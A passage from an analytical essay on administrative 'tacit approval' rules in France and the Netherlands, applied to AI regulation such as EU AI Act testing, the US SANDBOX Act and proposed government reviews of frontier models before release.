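The counts also leave out some requests for which silence means refusal. The agriculture ministry told Tardy that its figures exclude requests for money, administrative appeals and officials' requests about their own employment. The national total must exclude them too, because Portelli and Sueur took their 2,400 exceptions from 42 decrees, and their annex shows that the government needs no decree for these categories. The decrees also don't cover the 32 farming procedures that fall under special statutes or EU regulations,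 or about 50 ecology procedures for which older rules already treated silence as refusal. The true number of exceptions is therefore probably higher than 2,400.

### Procedures and requests

A count of procedures gives building permits and plutonium shipments the same weight, regardless of how many people request each. Suppose 50,000 people a year use one procedure in which silence means approval, and 500 people a year use each of nine others in which it means refusal. Silence would then mean approval for more than 90% of requests, even though nine of the ten procedures are exceptions.

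Silence could mean approval for most applications or only for a minority. It generally means approval for building permits, which are common, and many of the ecology ministry's exceptions concern rare events. But it means refusal when someone asks to register as a jobseeker, which must be one of the most heavily used procedures in France.

In *Question écrite n° 93360*, the conservative deputy Tabarot wrote in February 2016 that, according to certain studies she did not name, the exceptions excluded the great majority of requests to local authorities from the rule. The government conceded in its reply that the exceptions could make the reform look complicated, but it did not dispute her claim or give a figure of its own. It said that applicants could consult the published tables, and that every acknowledgement of a request had to state what silence would mean.

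To settle this dispute, the government would need to publish how many requests people make under each procedure every year and how many are still unanswered when the period ends. The second number matters because an applicant who gets a timely answer does not need tacit approval. In December 2015 the government told Morel-A-L'Huissier, in *Question écrite n° 88471*, that it had already released its list of tacit-approval procedures as open data. It had also invited firms to build simpler tools from the list, since the official version suited informed readers better than the general public. A ministry could add the number of requests to that list without changing any law.

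### Hazard, money and convenience

The justice ministry's 154 exceptions have the least obvious connection with danger. Only 36 are based on the four protective grounds, which include national security and public order. The ministry excluded the other 118 because of the subject of the decision or for good administration. It explained the figures by citing regulated professions, prisoners and decisions that affect how sentences are carried out.

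The 118 exceptions do not all exist for officials' convenience. Portelli and Sueur's annex gives the isolation of an adult prisoner as an example of an exception based on the decision's subject or good administration. Isolation can seriously harm a prisoner, and approving a request unexamined might also put other people at risk. A ministry can choose this looser ground for a dangerous matter, perhaps because it is easier to defend than a claim about public order.

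The ecology ministry's figures have the opposite problem. It based 233 exceptions on the four protective grounds and only 40 on the looser one, but the 233 include free emission allowances, where the State could recover a mistaken award. The legal ground a ministry cited is only a rough guide to the harm it feared. A better breakdown would require checking, for each procedure, who would suffer from a wrong approval and whether the authority could undo it.

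None of the counts shows how many exceptions protect public money, because the statute excludes financial requests automatically. Portelli and Sueur give a claim for compensation as an example. The exclusion has exceptions. If the public health insurer does not reply to some requests for dental treatment or physiotherapy, it must reimburse the patient. The State can evidently accept tacit approval of a payment when the sum is modest and a professional has prescribed the treatment.

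In 2023, the French respondents to ACA-Europe gave a more practical reason for exceptions. They said that lawmakers exclude tacit approval where it would be too difficult to apply, particularly where authorities would struggle to meet the deadline and would end up granting unlawful approvals. This gives slow offices a good argument for exemption, so the rule may be missing where applicants wait longest.

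The agriculture ministry promised in January 2015 to review its exceptions regularly and reduce their number. Eight years later, the French respondents to ACA-Europe still described the exceptions in general as relatively numerous, without counting them.

### Why the Senate called the results positive

Portelli and Sueur judged the results for State decisions broadly positive. They praised the government for meeting its deadline, making an inventory of its procedures and publishing the list of those in which silence means approval. These achievements in carrying out the law do not show that any applicant got an answer sooner or received a permit she would not otherwise have had.

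The senators' sources partly explain this emphasis. All ten people they heard worked for the government or the Conseil d'État. They did not hear from a builder, a sports club or a farmers' union, any of which could have told them whether offices had begun to answer applications.

Some of their colleagues were less impressed when the law committee discussed the report. Pierre-Yves Collombat said the reform was legislation for publicity and had made matters more complicated. Catherine Troendlé, who chaired the meeting, thought it was still hard to understand. Philippe Kaltenbach was more positive, saying that a third of the procedures was at least a first step.

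The report contains good evidence for the critics. A parent who wants to move a child to another school in the middle of a course gets approval after two months of silence, but has to wait three months if the school is outside her catchment area. If an older child applies for a preparatory class for the elite colleges, two months of silence means refusal. An application for a room in a university residence is refused after eight months of silence. Sueur worried that, after the publicity, people might believe in good faith that silence now meant approval for every decision.

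A student who wrongly takes silence to mean he has a room may stop looking for another, and someone who mistakes a refusal for an approval may miss the deadline for going to court. An acknowledgement stating whether silence means approval or refusal would prevent these mistakes, but Portelli and Sueur found that offices do not always send one unless the applicant asks.

The positive verdict and the criticism are compatible, because the senators mainly judged the government's preparation, while its critics judged what the public got. The report shows that about 800 more procedures came under tacit approval. The public could have gained a lot from this if offices often left those requests unanswered, but very little if they already answered nearly all of them.

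### Do authorities answer sooner?

Portelli and Sueur wrote that tacit approval was producing faster replies. They reasoned that officials must now answer in time to avoid approving something inappropriate or illegal, but they gave no waiting times from before or after the reform. The French respondents to ACA-Europe made much the same argument in 2023, describing the risk of unlawful tacit decisions as a spur to the administration.

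Tacit approval may put less pressure on officials to meet deadlines than it seems to. The same respondents say officials do not normally face disciplinary action just for missing a deadline. They attribute delays mainly to a growing number of requests and too few staff, and mention a sharp rise in demand in immigration, planning and welfare. But a residence permit application is treated as refused after four months without an answer, and requests for money are generally excluded from tacit approval. In immigration and welfare, therefore, officials usually have little reason to fear that a missed deadline will result in approval.

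The respondents also called missed deadlines only a relative problem in France, because the law supplies a decision when the period ends. That is reasonable for a builder with a tacit permit. But if the prefecture refuses a foreigner's residence permit by silence, he has a legal decision but doesn't know whether anyone has read his file.

The Netherlands has better evidence. At the end of 2009 it introduced general rules on tacit approval, which apply only where a statute says so. The Dutch act that implements the Services Directive applies them to every permit within the Directive's scope unless a statute makes an exception, and an environmental statute applied them to many building and environmental permits. *Remedies Against Administrative Silence in the Netherlands* (De Graaf, Hoogstra and Marseille, 2020) reports the results of an evaluation that the justice ministry's research centre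 commissioned in 2013. The evaluators surveyed 253 public bodies and interviewed officials in 16 interviews.

In the survey, 38% of the bodies said decisions came faster than before tacit approval was introduced, and 62% said they did not. Those that saw an improvement mostly attributed it to officials paying closer attention to deadlines. The bodies also reported how often they had let an approval arise by silence: 38% had never done so, 53% had done so between one and ten times, and 9% had done so more often. Most of these approvals were for environmental and planning permits.

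So most Dutch bodies had missed at least one deadline that triggered tacit approval, but few did so regularly. Officials may try hard to avoid this, as the theory holds, or most offices may already have been punctual. The evidence can't settle which explanation is right without data on how many applications each body handled or how often it was late before 2009.

The 38% figure is also weak evidence, for a similar reason. It reflects officials' opinions of their own offices, not measured waiting times. An office that cut its average wait by one day would count as a yes, as would one that halved it. The survey also gives a village and a large city equal weight, although the city may decide a hundred times as many applications. Officials might exaggerate the improvement to look diligent, or deny it because they dislike the rule.

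### A penalty as an alternative

The same evaluation also covered a fine for late decisions, which allows a comparison with tacit approval. If a Dutch authority is late, the applicant can send it a written notice of default. If the authority still has not decided two weeks later, it owes the applicant €23 a day for the first 14 days, €35 a day for the next 14 and €45 a day for the last 14, up to €1,442.

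The penalty had made decisions faster according to 33% of the bodies, and 38% said the same of tacit approval. The difference means little, because each percentage would have a margin of error of about six points even if the 253 bodies were a random sample and all of them answered both questions. Yet de Graaf and colleagues report that officials were much more reluctant to let an application be approved by silence than to pay the penalty. A penalty is annoying but manageable, whereas an unlawful permit can harm neighbours or competitors and lead to litigation.

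This is a problem for supporters of tacit approval, because a more frightening default did not clearly lead to more reported improvement. Perhaps offices that could speed up did so under either rule, and the others lacked the staff. But the two remedies applied to different sets of decisions, so the comparison is limited evidence. The interviews also gave a more favourable picture of the penalty than the survey did, with officials calling it an important incentive to meet the deadline.

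The survey on speed doesn't measure one advantage of tacit approval, which is that applicants can get a permit without complaining about a delay. About 70% of the bodies said that nobody had ever taken them to court for failing to decide in time. According to de Graaf and colleagues, applicants often want to stay on good terms with the authority and fear that even a notice of default will reduce their chances of a favourable decision. A remedy that works only when the applicant complains won't help these people.

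### Comparisons between countries

Comparing countries provides only limited evidence. In Malta, two months of silence always means refusal, yet the Maltese respondent to ACA-Europe said that missed deadlines were not a common problem. This suggests that an administration may be punctual without the threat of tacit approval. But the one-word answer reflects a court's impression, and courts see only the applicants who sue.

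Dragos and colleagues made the effectiveness of both defaults the central question of their comparative volume. Its tables cover lawsuits over silence in Germany, Serbia and Croatia, complaints to ombudsmen in Romania and Lithuania, and the share of Slovenian cases that authorities resolved on time in 2013 and 2016. None of them compares waiting times before and after a country changed its default. The chapters on France, Italy, Spain and Portugal have no tables or charts.

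The number of lawsuits over administrative silence is a poor measure of how long applicants wait. When a country moves from tacit refusal to tacit approval, fewer applicants should sue even if offices remain as slow as before, because those who get their permits have no reason to go to court.

Even for the Netherlands, de Graaf and colleagues know of no recent systematic research into how often authorities meet their deadlines. One of them, studying appeals in the administrative courts, found that authorities had ruled on objections to earlier decisions within the usual 18 weeks in only 45% of cases. This figure covers objections rather than first applications, and people who end up in court may have had unusually difficult cases. The finding shows that Dutch authorities still missed deadlines after the 2009 reforms, but not whether tacit approval reduced lateness.

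### Meeting the deadline without deciding sooner

An authority can avoid tacit approval in several ways that don't help the applicant. The most direct is to persuade the government to exempt the procedure or lengthen its period. Of the French State procedures in which silence means approval, 39% have a period longer than two months. An office with six months to answer can meet its deadline without working any faster than before.

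An authority can also gain time by asking late for a missing document. How much time it gains depends on whether the law pauses the decision period or restarts it. Suppose a Dutch café owner applies on 1 March for a permit that the authority must decide within eight weeks, by 26 April. On 19 April the authority asks for a drawing, and she sends it on 29 April. Dutch law only pauses the period while she completes the file, so the authority still has the seven days that remained when it asked, and must decide by 6 May. If the period started again once the file was complete, as it does under Article 13 of the Services Directive, the authority would have until 24 June.

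De Graaf and colleagues point out that the Dutch method seems to conflict with the Directive's wording. But it protects better against the abuse that Lipietz described in the French Senate, because a request in the last week no longer gives the authority another full period.

Extensions can also become routine. For many Dutch environmental permits, the authority could add six weeks to the initial eight. The general French rule does not let an authority extend the deadline for a single file, but some special codes do. The French respondents to ACA-Europe mention planning permits, where the examination period can grow by several months, and environmental authorisations, where the authority can add up to two months by a reasoned order. It can add more if the applicant agrees, and an applicant who needs the permit will find it hard to refuse.

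De Graaf and colleagues report that Dutch officials also ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit their applications when an authority is about to miss a deadline, and that applicants often agree because they too want a real decision. The official record could then show a withdrawn application and a punctual decision on a new one, even though the café owner waited through both periods.

Some bodies told the Dutch researchers that they refuse applications when time is running out, to be safe. The café owner then has to file an objection to get the examination she should have had in the first place. The survey cannot show how common this practice is, because it was reported in answers to an open question.

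A French office can even benefit when an applicant writes to the wrong authority. That authority must forward the request to the right one, but Sueur told the law committee that there is no penalty if it doesn't. As Portelli remarked, if a small town hall cannot work out where to send the letter, the period for tacit approval will never start.

### What a tacit permit is worth

Even when the default applies, the applicant may not get what a timely approval would have given her. Under the Dutch environmental rules that de Graaf and colleagues describe, a tacit permit takes effect only after the authority has announced it and the six-week objection period has passed. If somebody objects, the permit holder normally has to wait for a decision on the objection as well. The authority should announce the permit within two weeks, but critics doubted that an authority that had just missed the deadline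 for its decision would meet this one. The applicant can demand the announcement, claim a penalty if it does not come and eventually ask a court to order it.

For other tacit permits, the general Dutch rules are more favourable. The permit takes effect without an announcement and includes the authority's standard conditions. A café that gets a terrace permit by silence, for example, has to close the terrace at the same hour as its neighbours. Within six weeks of announcing the permit, the authority can add conditions or revoke it if this is necessary to prevent serious harm to the public interest. It must then compensate the holder for any resulting loss.

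These safeguards protect third parties from some of the worst mistakes. They also make a tacit permit less attractive than an express one, which helps explain why applicants agree to withdraw and start again. A café owner who has to buy furniture and hire waiters may prefer a firm decision in ten weeks to a vulnerable permit in eight.

### How to measure the effect on speed

The French reform offered a good way to test whether tacit approval makes authorities faster. About 800 State procedures switched to tacit approval on the same day in November 2014, while 2,400 did not. An evaluator could compare waiting times in both groups before and after that date. If, for example, the average fell from 70 days to 55 in the procedures that switched and from 70 to 65 in the others, the reform could plausibly explain about 10 days of the 15-day drop.

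The comparison could mislead because ministries did not choose the exceptions at random. If they exempted offices that faced a growing number of requests, waits there would have lengthened anyway, and the reform would look more effective than it was. Local authorities provide a check because they adopted the rule a year after the State. If their answers became faster only after November 2015, a general improvement in public administration would be less likely to explain the change.

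For each application, the evaluator would need to know when the applicant first applied and when she could use her permit. An application that she withdrew and resubmitted should count as one case, and so should an application that the authority refused and then approved after an objection. Otherwise an office could improve its figures with the methods described above. The evaluator should also report tacit approvals separately, because a permit granted by default on day 60 shortens the applicant's wait without showing that any official worked faster.

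Decisions made just before the deadline would be particularly informative. If tacit approval puts pressure on officials, many decisions should come in the last week. The evaluator could compare refusals from that week with earlier ones. If courts and authorities later overturned a much larger share of the late refusals, that would suggest officials were refusing applications to prevent tacit approval and leaving the proper examination until afterwards.

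## Where AI law already treats silence as approval

When EU legislators applied tacit approval to artificial intelligence, they had little evidence that it makes authorities faster. The *EU AI Act* (2024) treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants and systems for border control. A firm that wants to test one of these systems on real people before selling it needs approval from the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on AI products. Under Article 60(4)(b), the test counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days.

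### Thirty days for a testing plan

Suppose a firm has written software that ranks job applications and wants to try it at a supermarket chain. On 1 March it sends the authority a plan covering the test's aims, methods, participants, place and duration. If the authority has not answered by 31 March, the test and the plan count as approved, and the firm can start in April.

Article 60 is stricter on the authority than Article 13 of the Services Directive because it has no rule about a complete file and allows no extension. Asking for a missing document on day 29 does not give the authority another month. If it still has doubts about a difficult plan when the deadline arrives, it has to object or let the test go ahead. It could send a letter of questions, but it is unclear whether that would count as "an answer". If it objects, Article 76 requires it to give its grounds and explain how the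 firm can challenge them.

The default does not apply where national law "does not provide for a tacit approval", and the firm then has to wait for an express authorisation. So the result depends on a country's legal tradition, not on how dangerous the test is. In Malta, where silence always means refusal, the firm would presumably have to wait. France's general rule would probably be enough for tacit approval, unless the government has made an exception.

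Germany is harder to classify because its law recognises tacit approval only where a special statute provides for it. If the exception applies wherever national law has no tacit approval for this kind of test, firms cannot get approval by silence in Germany until its legislature provides for it. If the exception applies only to countries with no tacit approval at all, the 30-day rule applies in Germany. The second reading gives the EU rule more effect, since under the first it adds little to what national law already provides. A firm that tests in two countries has to send its plan to both authorities, so it could have approval by silence in one while it waits in the other.

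New authorities may also miss many deadlines at first. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, listed delays in designating national authorities among the problems that threatened the high-risk rules. Until a government designates an authority, the firm has nobody to send its plan to, so the 30 days cannot start.

### What the firm still has to do

Silence satisfies only one of the eleven conditions that Article 60(4) sets for a test. A firm that fails any of the other ten breaks the law, even if no official read its plan.

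Before starting, the firm must register the test under an EU-wide identification number and have an office or a legal representative in the EU. It must also find qualified people to oversee the test and agree with the supermarket on who is responsible for what. The test may last six months, and the firm can extend it for another six only by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why it needs the extra time. A test approved because the authority missed its deadline can therefore run for a year.

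Job applicants must give informed consent before they take part. Under Article 61, the firm must tell them the test's purpose, how long they will be involved and how to ask for the software's output to be reversed or disregarded. It must also give them the test's identification number and a contact. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. They are in a better position than the sports club's neighbour in France, because the firm has to tell them about the test even if the authority has lost the plan.

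The condition that most limits the harm from a silent approval is that people must be able to reverse and disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. This is meant to keep out of the test the kind of damage that the strongest French exceptions concern, which nobody can undo, but it can't do so completely. If the software wrongly ranks a good applicant last, the supermarket can correct the ranking, but that won't help her much once someone else has the job.

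The protection is weakest for police systems. The firm can test one without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as long as the test does not harm the people involved and the firm deletes their data afterwards. It also registers the test in a non-public section of the EU database. People who don't know about a test cannot withdraw or complain, yet Article 60 still treats 30 days of silence from the authority as approval, as it does for other systems. Any ethical review that EU or national law requires must still take place, and it may catch some bad plans that the authority missed.

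Article 60 also requires governments to let the authority carry out unannounced inspections. Under Article 76, the authority can suspend or end a test, or require changes, if it learns of a serious incident or has other grounds to think that the conditions are not met. It can do this at any point in the test, with no equivalent of France's four-month limit. It cannot stop a test merely because it would have refused the plan, but this should rarely matter, since a badly designed test will often breach one of the conditions, such as effective oversight.

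An authority too short of staff to read a plan in 30 days may not inspect the test either. The firm must report serious incidents and anyone can complain about a suspected breach, so deaths and injuries are likely to come to light. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a firm could run a biased ranking for months without noticing.

Elsewhere in the European Union's AI Act, silence upholds a restriction. If a national authority provisionally bans an AI system it has found dangerous, the other national authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If none does, the ban counts as justified. For practices the Act prohibits outright, the period is 30 days. This default is easier to defend than the one for tests, because an official has already evaluated the system.

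### Medical devices, machinery and cars

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the 30-day rule and extended it to more tests. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 60 originally covered a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and policing. It now also covers high-risk AI in products listed in Section A of the Act's first annex, including medical devices.

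A test of software that helps doctors read scans can therefore count as approved if the authority stays silent, but only under the AI Act. EU and national rules on testing medical products still apply, so a hospital may need another permission that silence does not grant.

AI in cars and aircraft falls under Section B of the same annex, and the amendment moved machinery there too. A new Article 60a lets each government decide whether to allow tests of these systems. A government that allows them must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. According to the European Union's *Art. 60a AI Act*, the framework must require a testing plan "to be agreed" between the firm and the authority.

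| Condition in Article 60(4) | Under Article 60a |
|---|---|
| The firm submits a plan to the authority | The firm and the authority agree on a plan |
| The authority approves, or 30 days pass without an answer | Not carried over |
| The firm registers the test | Not carried over |
| Presence in the EU, data transfers, time limit, vulnerable people, partners, consent and oversight | Carried over |
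| People can reverse and disregard the system's output | Not carried over |

The plain wording rules out approval by silence, because an authority that has not replied has not agreed. Article 60a does not expressly forbid a government from writing deemed agreement into its framework, but doing so would be hard to reconcile with the word "agreed" or with the duty to ensure a high level of protection for health and safety.

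In their recitals, the legislators explained the separate article by saying that these products already have their own rules and procedures and are mostly outside the AI Act's direct reach. The last row of the table suggests they may also have wanted an official to agree to the plan where a mistake could not be undone. A recruiter can disregard a ranking, but nobody can undo a car's braking on a motorway. Medical software can also do permanent harm, however, and it came under the 30-day rule. Articles 60 and 60a are therefore weak evidence that the legislators chose the default according to the danger.

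The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. But the same amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for products. Until then, the firm with the ranking software can generally sell it without meeting those requirements, so it has less reason to ask for a test. It may take years to learn how often authorities miss the 30-day deadline.

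### Why silence decides nothing for the largest models

The 30-day rule does not cover the release of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which developers build into products such as chatbots. Under Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities counts as having systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

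Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

None of these articles requires the Commission to approve the model before release. The developer has no application pending, so the Commission's silence neither approves nor refuses anything. This makes the scheme a notification system. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

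If the Commission does nothing, the developer can release its model, much as if silence had approved it. But the developer gains no right to keep the model on the market, so the Commission can act later without first finding grounds to undo a permit. The drawback for the public is that the Commission has no deadline, so there is no date on which it clearly failed to do its job, as there is when a licensing office lets a permit through by silence.

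A developer whose model passes the computing threshold can argue to the Commission that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model itself, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Article 52 sets no deadline for answering either request and does not say what happens if the Commission fails to answer. A designated model presumably keeps its status until the Commission changes it, and a developer whose model passed the threshold would be unwise to treat silence as an exemption.

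Some products built on these models need an independent assessment before sale. In 2026, the European Union made the Commission's AI Office responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. Outside certification bodies do the assessments on the Commission's behalf. The new provision sets no period after which silence replaces the assessment, so the developer has to wait. But the assessment covers a particular use, such as identifying people by their faces, not everything the model could help someone do.

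### The American bill on waivers

A bill in the US Senate would similarly treat silence as approval when firms request exemptions from federal rules. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* in September 2025, and it had not become law by February 2026. Firms could apply for temporary waivers to test AI products or offer them to consumers. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, the bill's backers said it would let developers experiment "while still preserving accountability".

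The firm would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who would have 14 days to send the application to each agency whose rules it affects. An agency would have 90 days to approve or deny the waiver and could request one 30-day extension. If an agency sent no record of its decision in time, the director "shall presume" that it does not object and "may proceed with the application".

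Supporters and opponents have both described this as automatic approval. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that defends the bill, says an unanswered application counts as approved and thinks this will prevent gridlock. An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objects that the bill would "automatically grant waivers". The bill's wording is weaker, because "may" appears to leave the director free not to proceed. Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations* more accurately reports that the director is permitted to presume the agency does not object.

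The firm, the director and the head of the agency would also have to sign a written agreement before a waiver took effect, so an agency that never answered might still be able to block the waiver by not signing. The bill leaves this unclear, because it requires the agreement for waivers granted by an agency, or by the director on appeal, but does not mention waivers that go ahead because the agency did not answer.

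Even if everyone signs, the agreement must include terms for reducing the risks described in the agency's record of its decision, and a silent agency has not written that record. The French fish farms had the same problem with their emission limits. The director could instead use the risks that the firm listed in its application, but the firm would then largely be writing its own conditions.

Silent approval could have a greater effect under this bill than under Article 60. A European firm with a silent approval must still meet the other conditions for its test, but the American waiver would exempt a firm from a rule that an agency had adopted, perhaps to protect health, even if a statute had required the agency to adopt it. A waiver would last two years, and the firm could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. If the firm broke the agreement, the director would have to give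 it 30 days to fix the breach before revoking the waiver, a delay that Article 76 of the AI Act does not require.

The director could also apply for a waiver himself and then presume the agency's consent if it missed the deadline. When a firm applied and the agency refused, the director could overturn the refusal on appeal. An agency might therefore gain little by working hard to answer in time.

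The James Madison Institute's best argument is that start-ups, unlike large technology companies, cannot afford to deal with complicated rules. This supports giving small firms a quick answer. It is a weaker reason to let the largest companies use the same default, and the bill does not limit waivers by firm size.

The SANDBOX Act would not create a review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A developer would need a waiver only if an existing federal rule hindered its plans. Neither the bill nor the EU's AI Act gives an outside reviewer a fixed period to examine a frontier model before release, so neither settles what that reviewer's silence would mean.

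## Whether the exceptions carry over to dangerous AI capabilities

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) answers the question that the AI Act and the SANDBOX Act leave open. It proposes that Congress require a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, would carry out the evaluation. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

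This differs a little from tacit approval, because CAISI could only recommend safeguards and could not block a release even if it finished on time. Its silence would only end the developer's duty to wait. The public would not see CAISI's findings, which the developer would otherwise have to disclose along with its response.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026, comes closer to tacit approval. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model. It would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing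 the model, but could release it anyway if the government did not finish in time.

*United States*, Tam's survey of the new rules for frontier AI, notes that none of the federal proposals for mandatory requirements has become law. The existing American arrangement is voluntary. President Trump told agencies in an executive order of 2 June 2026 (The White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If the government's testers have not replied after 30 days, the developer can go ahead.

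### The argument from the exceptions

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to carry out severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon, or to give substantial help with it. The exceptions to tacit approval suggest an argument against releasing such a model by silence:

1. Lawmakers who favoured tacit approval withheld it where an unexamined approval could do grave or irreversible harm to third parties.
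2. Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities could do such harm.
3. So silence should not approve its release.

The French decrees and the EU judgments on pollution support the first premise, and AI developers themselves assert the second. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's proposals, reaches much the same conclusion without arguing from permits. She objects that automatic permission "inverts the usual precautionary logic", since the model is released because the regulator is too busy. Extending the exceptions from plutonium shipments to AI models is an inference, because the French ministries that wrote them were not thinking about frontier models.

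Lawmakers can be wrong, so the argument also needs the premise that their reason was good and applies to AI. For the stronger exceptions, the best reason was to prevent irreversible damage to people who could not protect themselves. Supporters of tacit approval accepted this reason, which gives it some weight. Even Portelli and Sueur mainly wanted to cut the exceptions made for good administration.

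Those exceptions also raise the obvious objection to the first premise. Many French exceptions protect budgets or convenience, so an exception does not by itself show danger. This means the number of exceptions cannot prove that caution is normal. But it does little to weaken the argument above, which needs only cases such as the outdoor release of modified organisms, and those would remain even if France removed boat registrations from the list.

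A harder objection is that silence still approves some dangerous things. In France these are mostly renewals, where an official has already examined the applicant once. The EU's AI Act lets 30 days of silence approve certain tests of high-risk AI, but it requires that people can reverse the tested system's output. A first public release of a more capable model has neither safeguard.

The evidence for the second premise mostly concerns what could happen. OpenAI lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of human control among risks that could end in catastrophe. In a framework for regulating the most capable models, Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, calls the potential harms severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term. Developers may have an interest in making their products sound powerful. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes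 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note from November, points out that no incident the leading developers had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

That record should lower estimates of how often a release does serious harm. But it doesn't show how bad the worst release would be, just as a run of safe plutonium shipments doesn't show how bad the worst accident would be. The premise is only that a release could do serious harm. The likelihood of that harm matters for where to draw the line, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

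Third parties are certainly exposed, since a hospital cannot choose which model an attacker uses against it. But it can repair its software if it learns of a flaw early enough, and the executive order relies on this by giving selected partners early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. Delaying a model can therefore protect people even when the reviewer does nothing, provided that defenders have access in the meantime, whereas delaying a travel agency's licence protects nobody unless an official uses the time to read the file.

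### Which models need an express answer

Most models are not dangerous, so the exception needs a threshold. Making a firm wait for the NSA before it sells software that sorts invoices would burden the firm without preventing any harm.

Legislators could use the computing power used to train a model to decide whether the rules cover it. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill by Mitt Romney and four other senators, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The model also had to be general-purpose, or designed to produce outputs about such subjects as biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. Anthropic proposes a lower threshold, 10²⁵, but would apply the rules only to developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

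A developer knows how much computing power it used, so nobody has to wait for an official to find out. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and Anthropic expects that training a dangerous model may eventually take less of it. The 2024 bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend any changes to the definition at least every two years, which is slow for AI.

The executive order uses capability instead. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered", with the help of a classified test of their cyber abilities. This measures the danger more directly, though it leaves out biology. It also creates a second kind of administrative silence, because a developer may ask whether its model is covered and get no reply. That hardly matters under a voluntary scheme, but under a mandatory one it could matter more than the default for the review itself, since an unanswered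 question might let a model skip the review. A sensible fix would be to treat every model above a computing threshold as covered until a test shows otherwise, and to let the NSA add smaller ones.

New versions of an old model raise a different problem. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation. A minor update resembles the renewal of a scrapyard's approval, so silence could reasonably count as approval. But suppose each version scores 10% higher than the one before, and the law requires a review only when a version scores at least 20% higher than its predecessor. After ten versions, the score would be about 2.6 times the original without another review. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last one a reviewer examined.

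### A reviewer that never finishes

Refusal by default could let an understaffed reviewer block releases indefinitely. Much of the evidence for this worry comes from Khan, who dislikes OpenAI's default. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but she thinks it will be harder to hire experts, whom the industry can pay more, and to cover the cost of classified computing facilities. A developer could submit everything on time and still wait months because CAISI had too few biologists. Its customers would also wait, including a bank that wanted to use the model to find flaws in the bank's own systems.

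Silence might also be deliberate. A government that disliked a company could leave its application unanswered, without writing down a reason for a court to examine. American policy in 2026 gives developers some grounds for concern, since Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a volatile shift towards ad hoc control. Anthropic's framework would forbid an agency to favour or disadvantage a developer on grounds unrelated to its models' capabilities or evaluation record, but that rule is hard to enforce when the agency does not answer.

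Even if the argument from the exceptions succeeds, it is only a reason not to approve an unexamined model. It doesn't justify an endless wait for a decision, so tacit refusal alone is a poor rule for AI.

Understaffing is a weaker excuse for AI reviews than for ordinary permits, however. French ministries had thousands of procedures, each with its own stream of applicants, whereas Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted four models a year, CAISI would have 20 reviews, and a budget of $100 million would come to $5 million per review. CAISI would also have other duties, and Khan expects that new versions and internal uses could increase the number of reviews, but a legislature that wants them can still afford them.

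Tacit approval makes it easier for a government to avoid paying for reviews. Under OpenAI's proposal, a government that wanted fewer reviews could cut CAISI's budget and let the deadlines pass, without repealing anything. OpenAI says the requirement should begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, but capacity can shrink later.

OpenAI's proposals would also bar federal agencies, but not the public, from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. If CAISI ran out of time and no other recognised body had tested the model, a hospital could still buy it, but the Department of Health could not.

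Competition with China is the other common reason for letting models through. Chatham House reports that the Trump administration fears, among other things, that regulation would make America lose its edge, and that lobbying led to the cut from 90 days to 30. American developers could lose business during a long review if foreign developers faced none. The 2024 bill partly addressed this by covering any model accessible to users in the United States, wherever its developer was. But it would have been difficult to enforce against a foreign group that posted its model online for anyone to copy.

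### Hosted models and published weights

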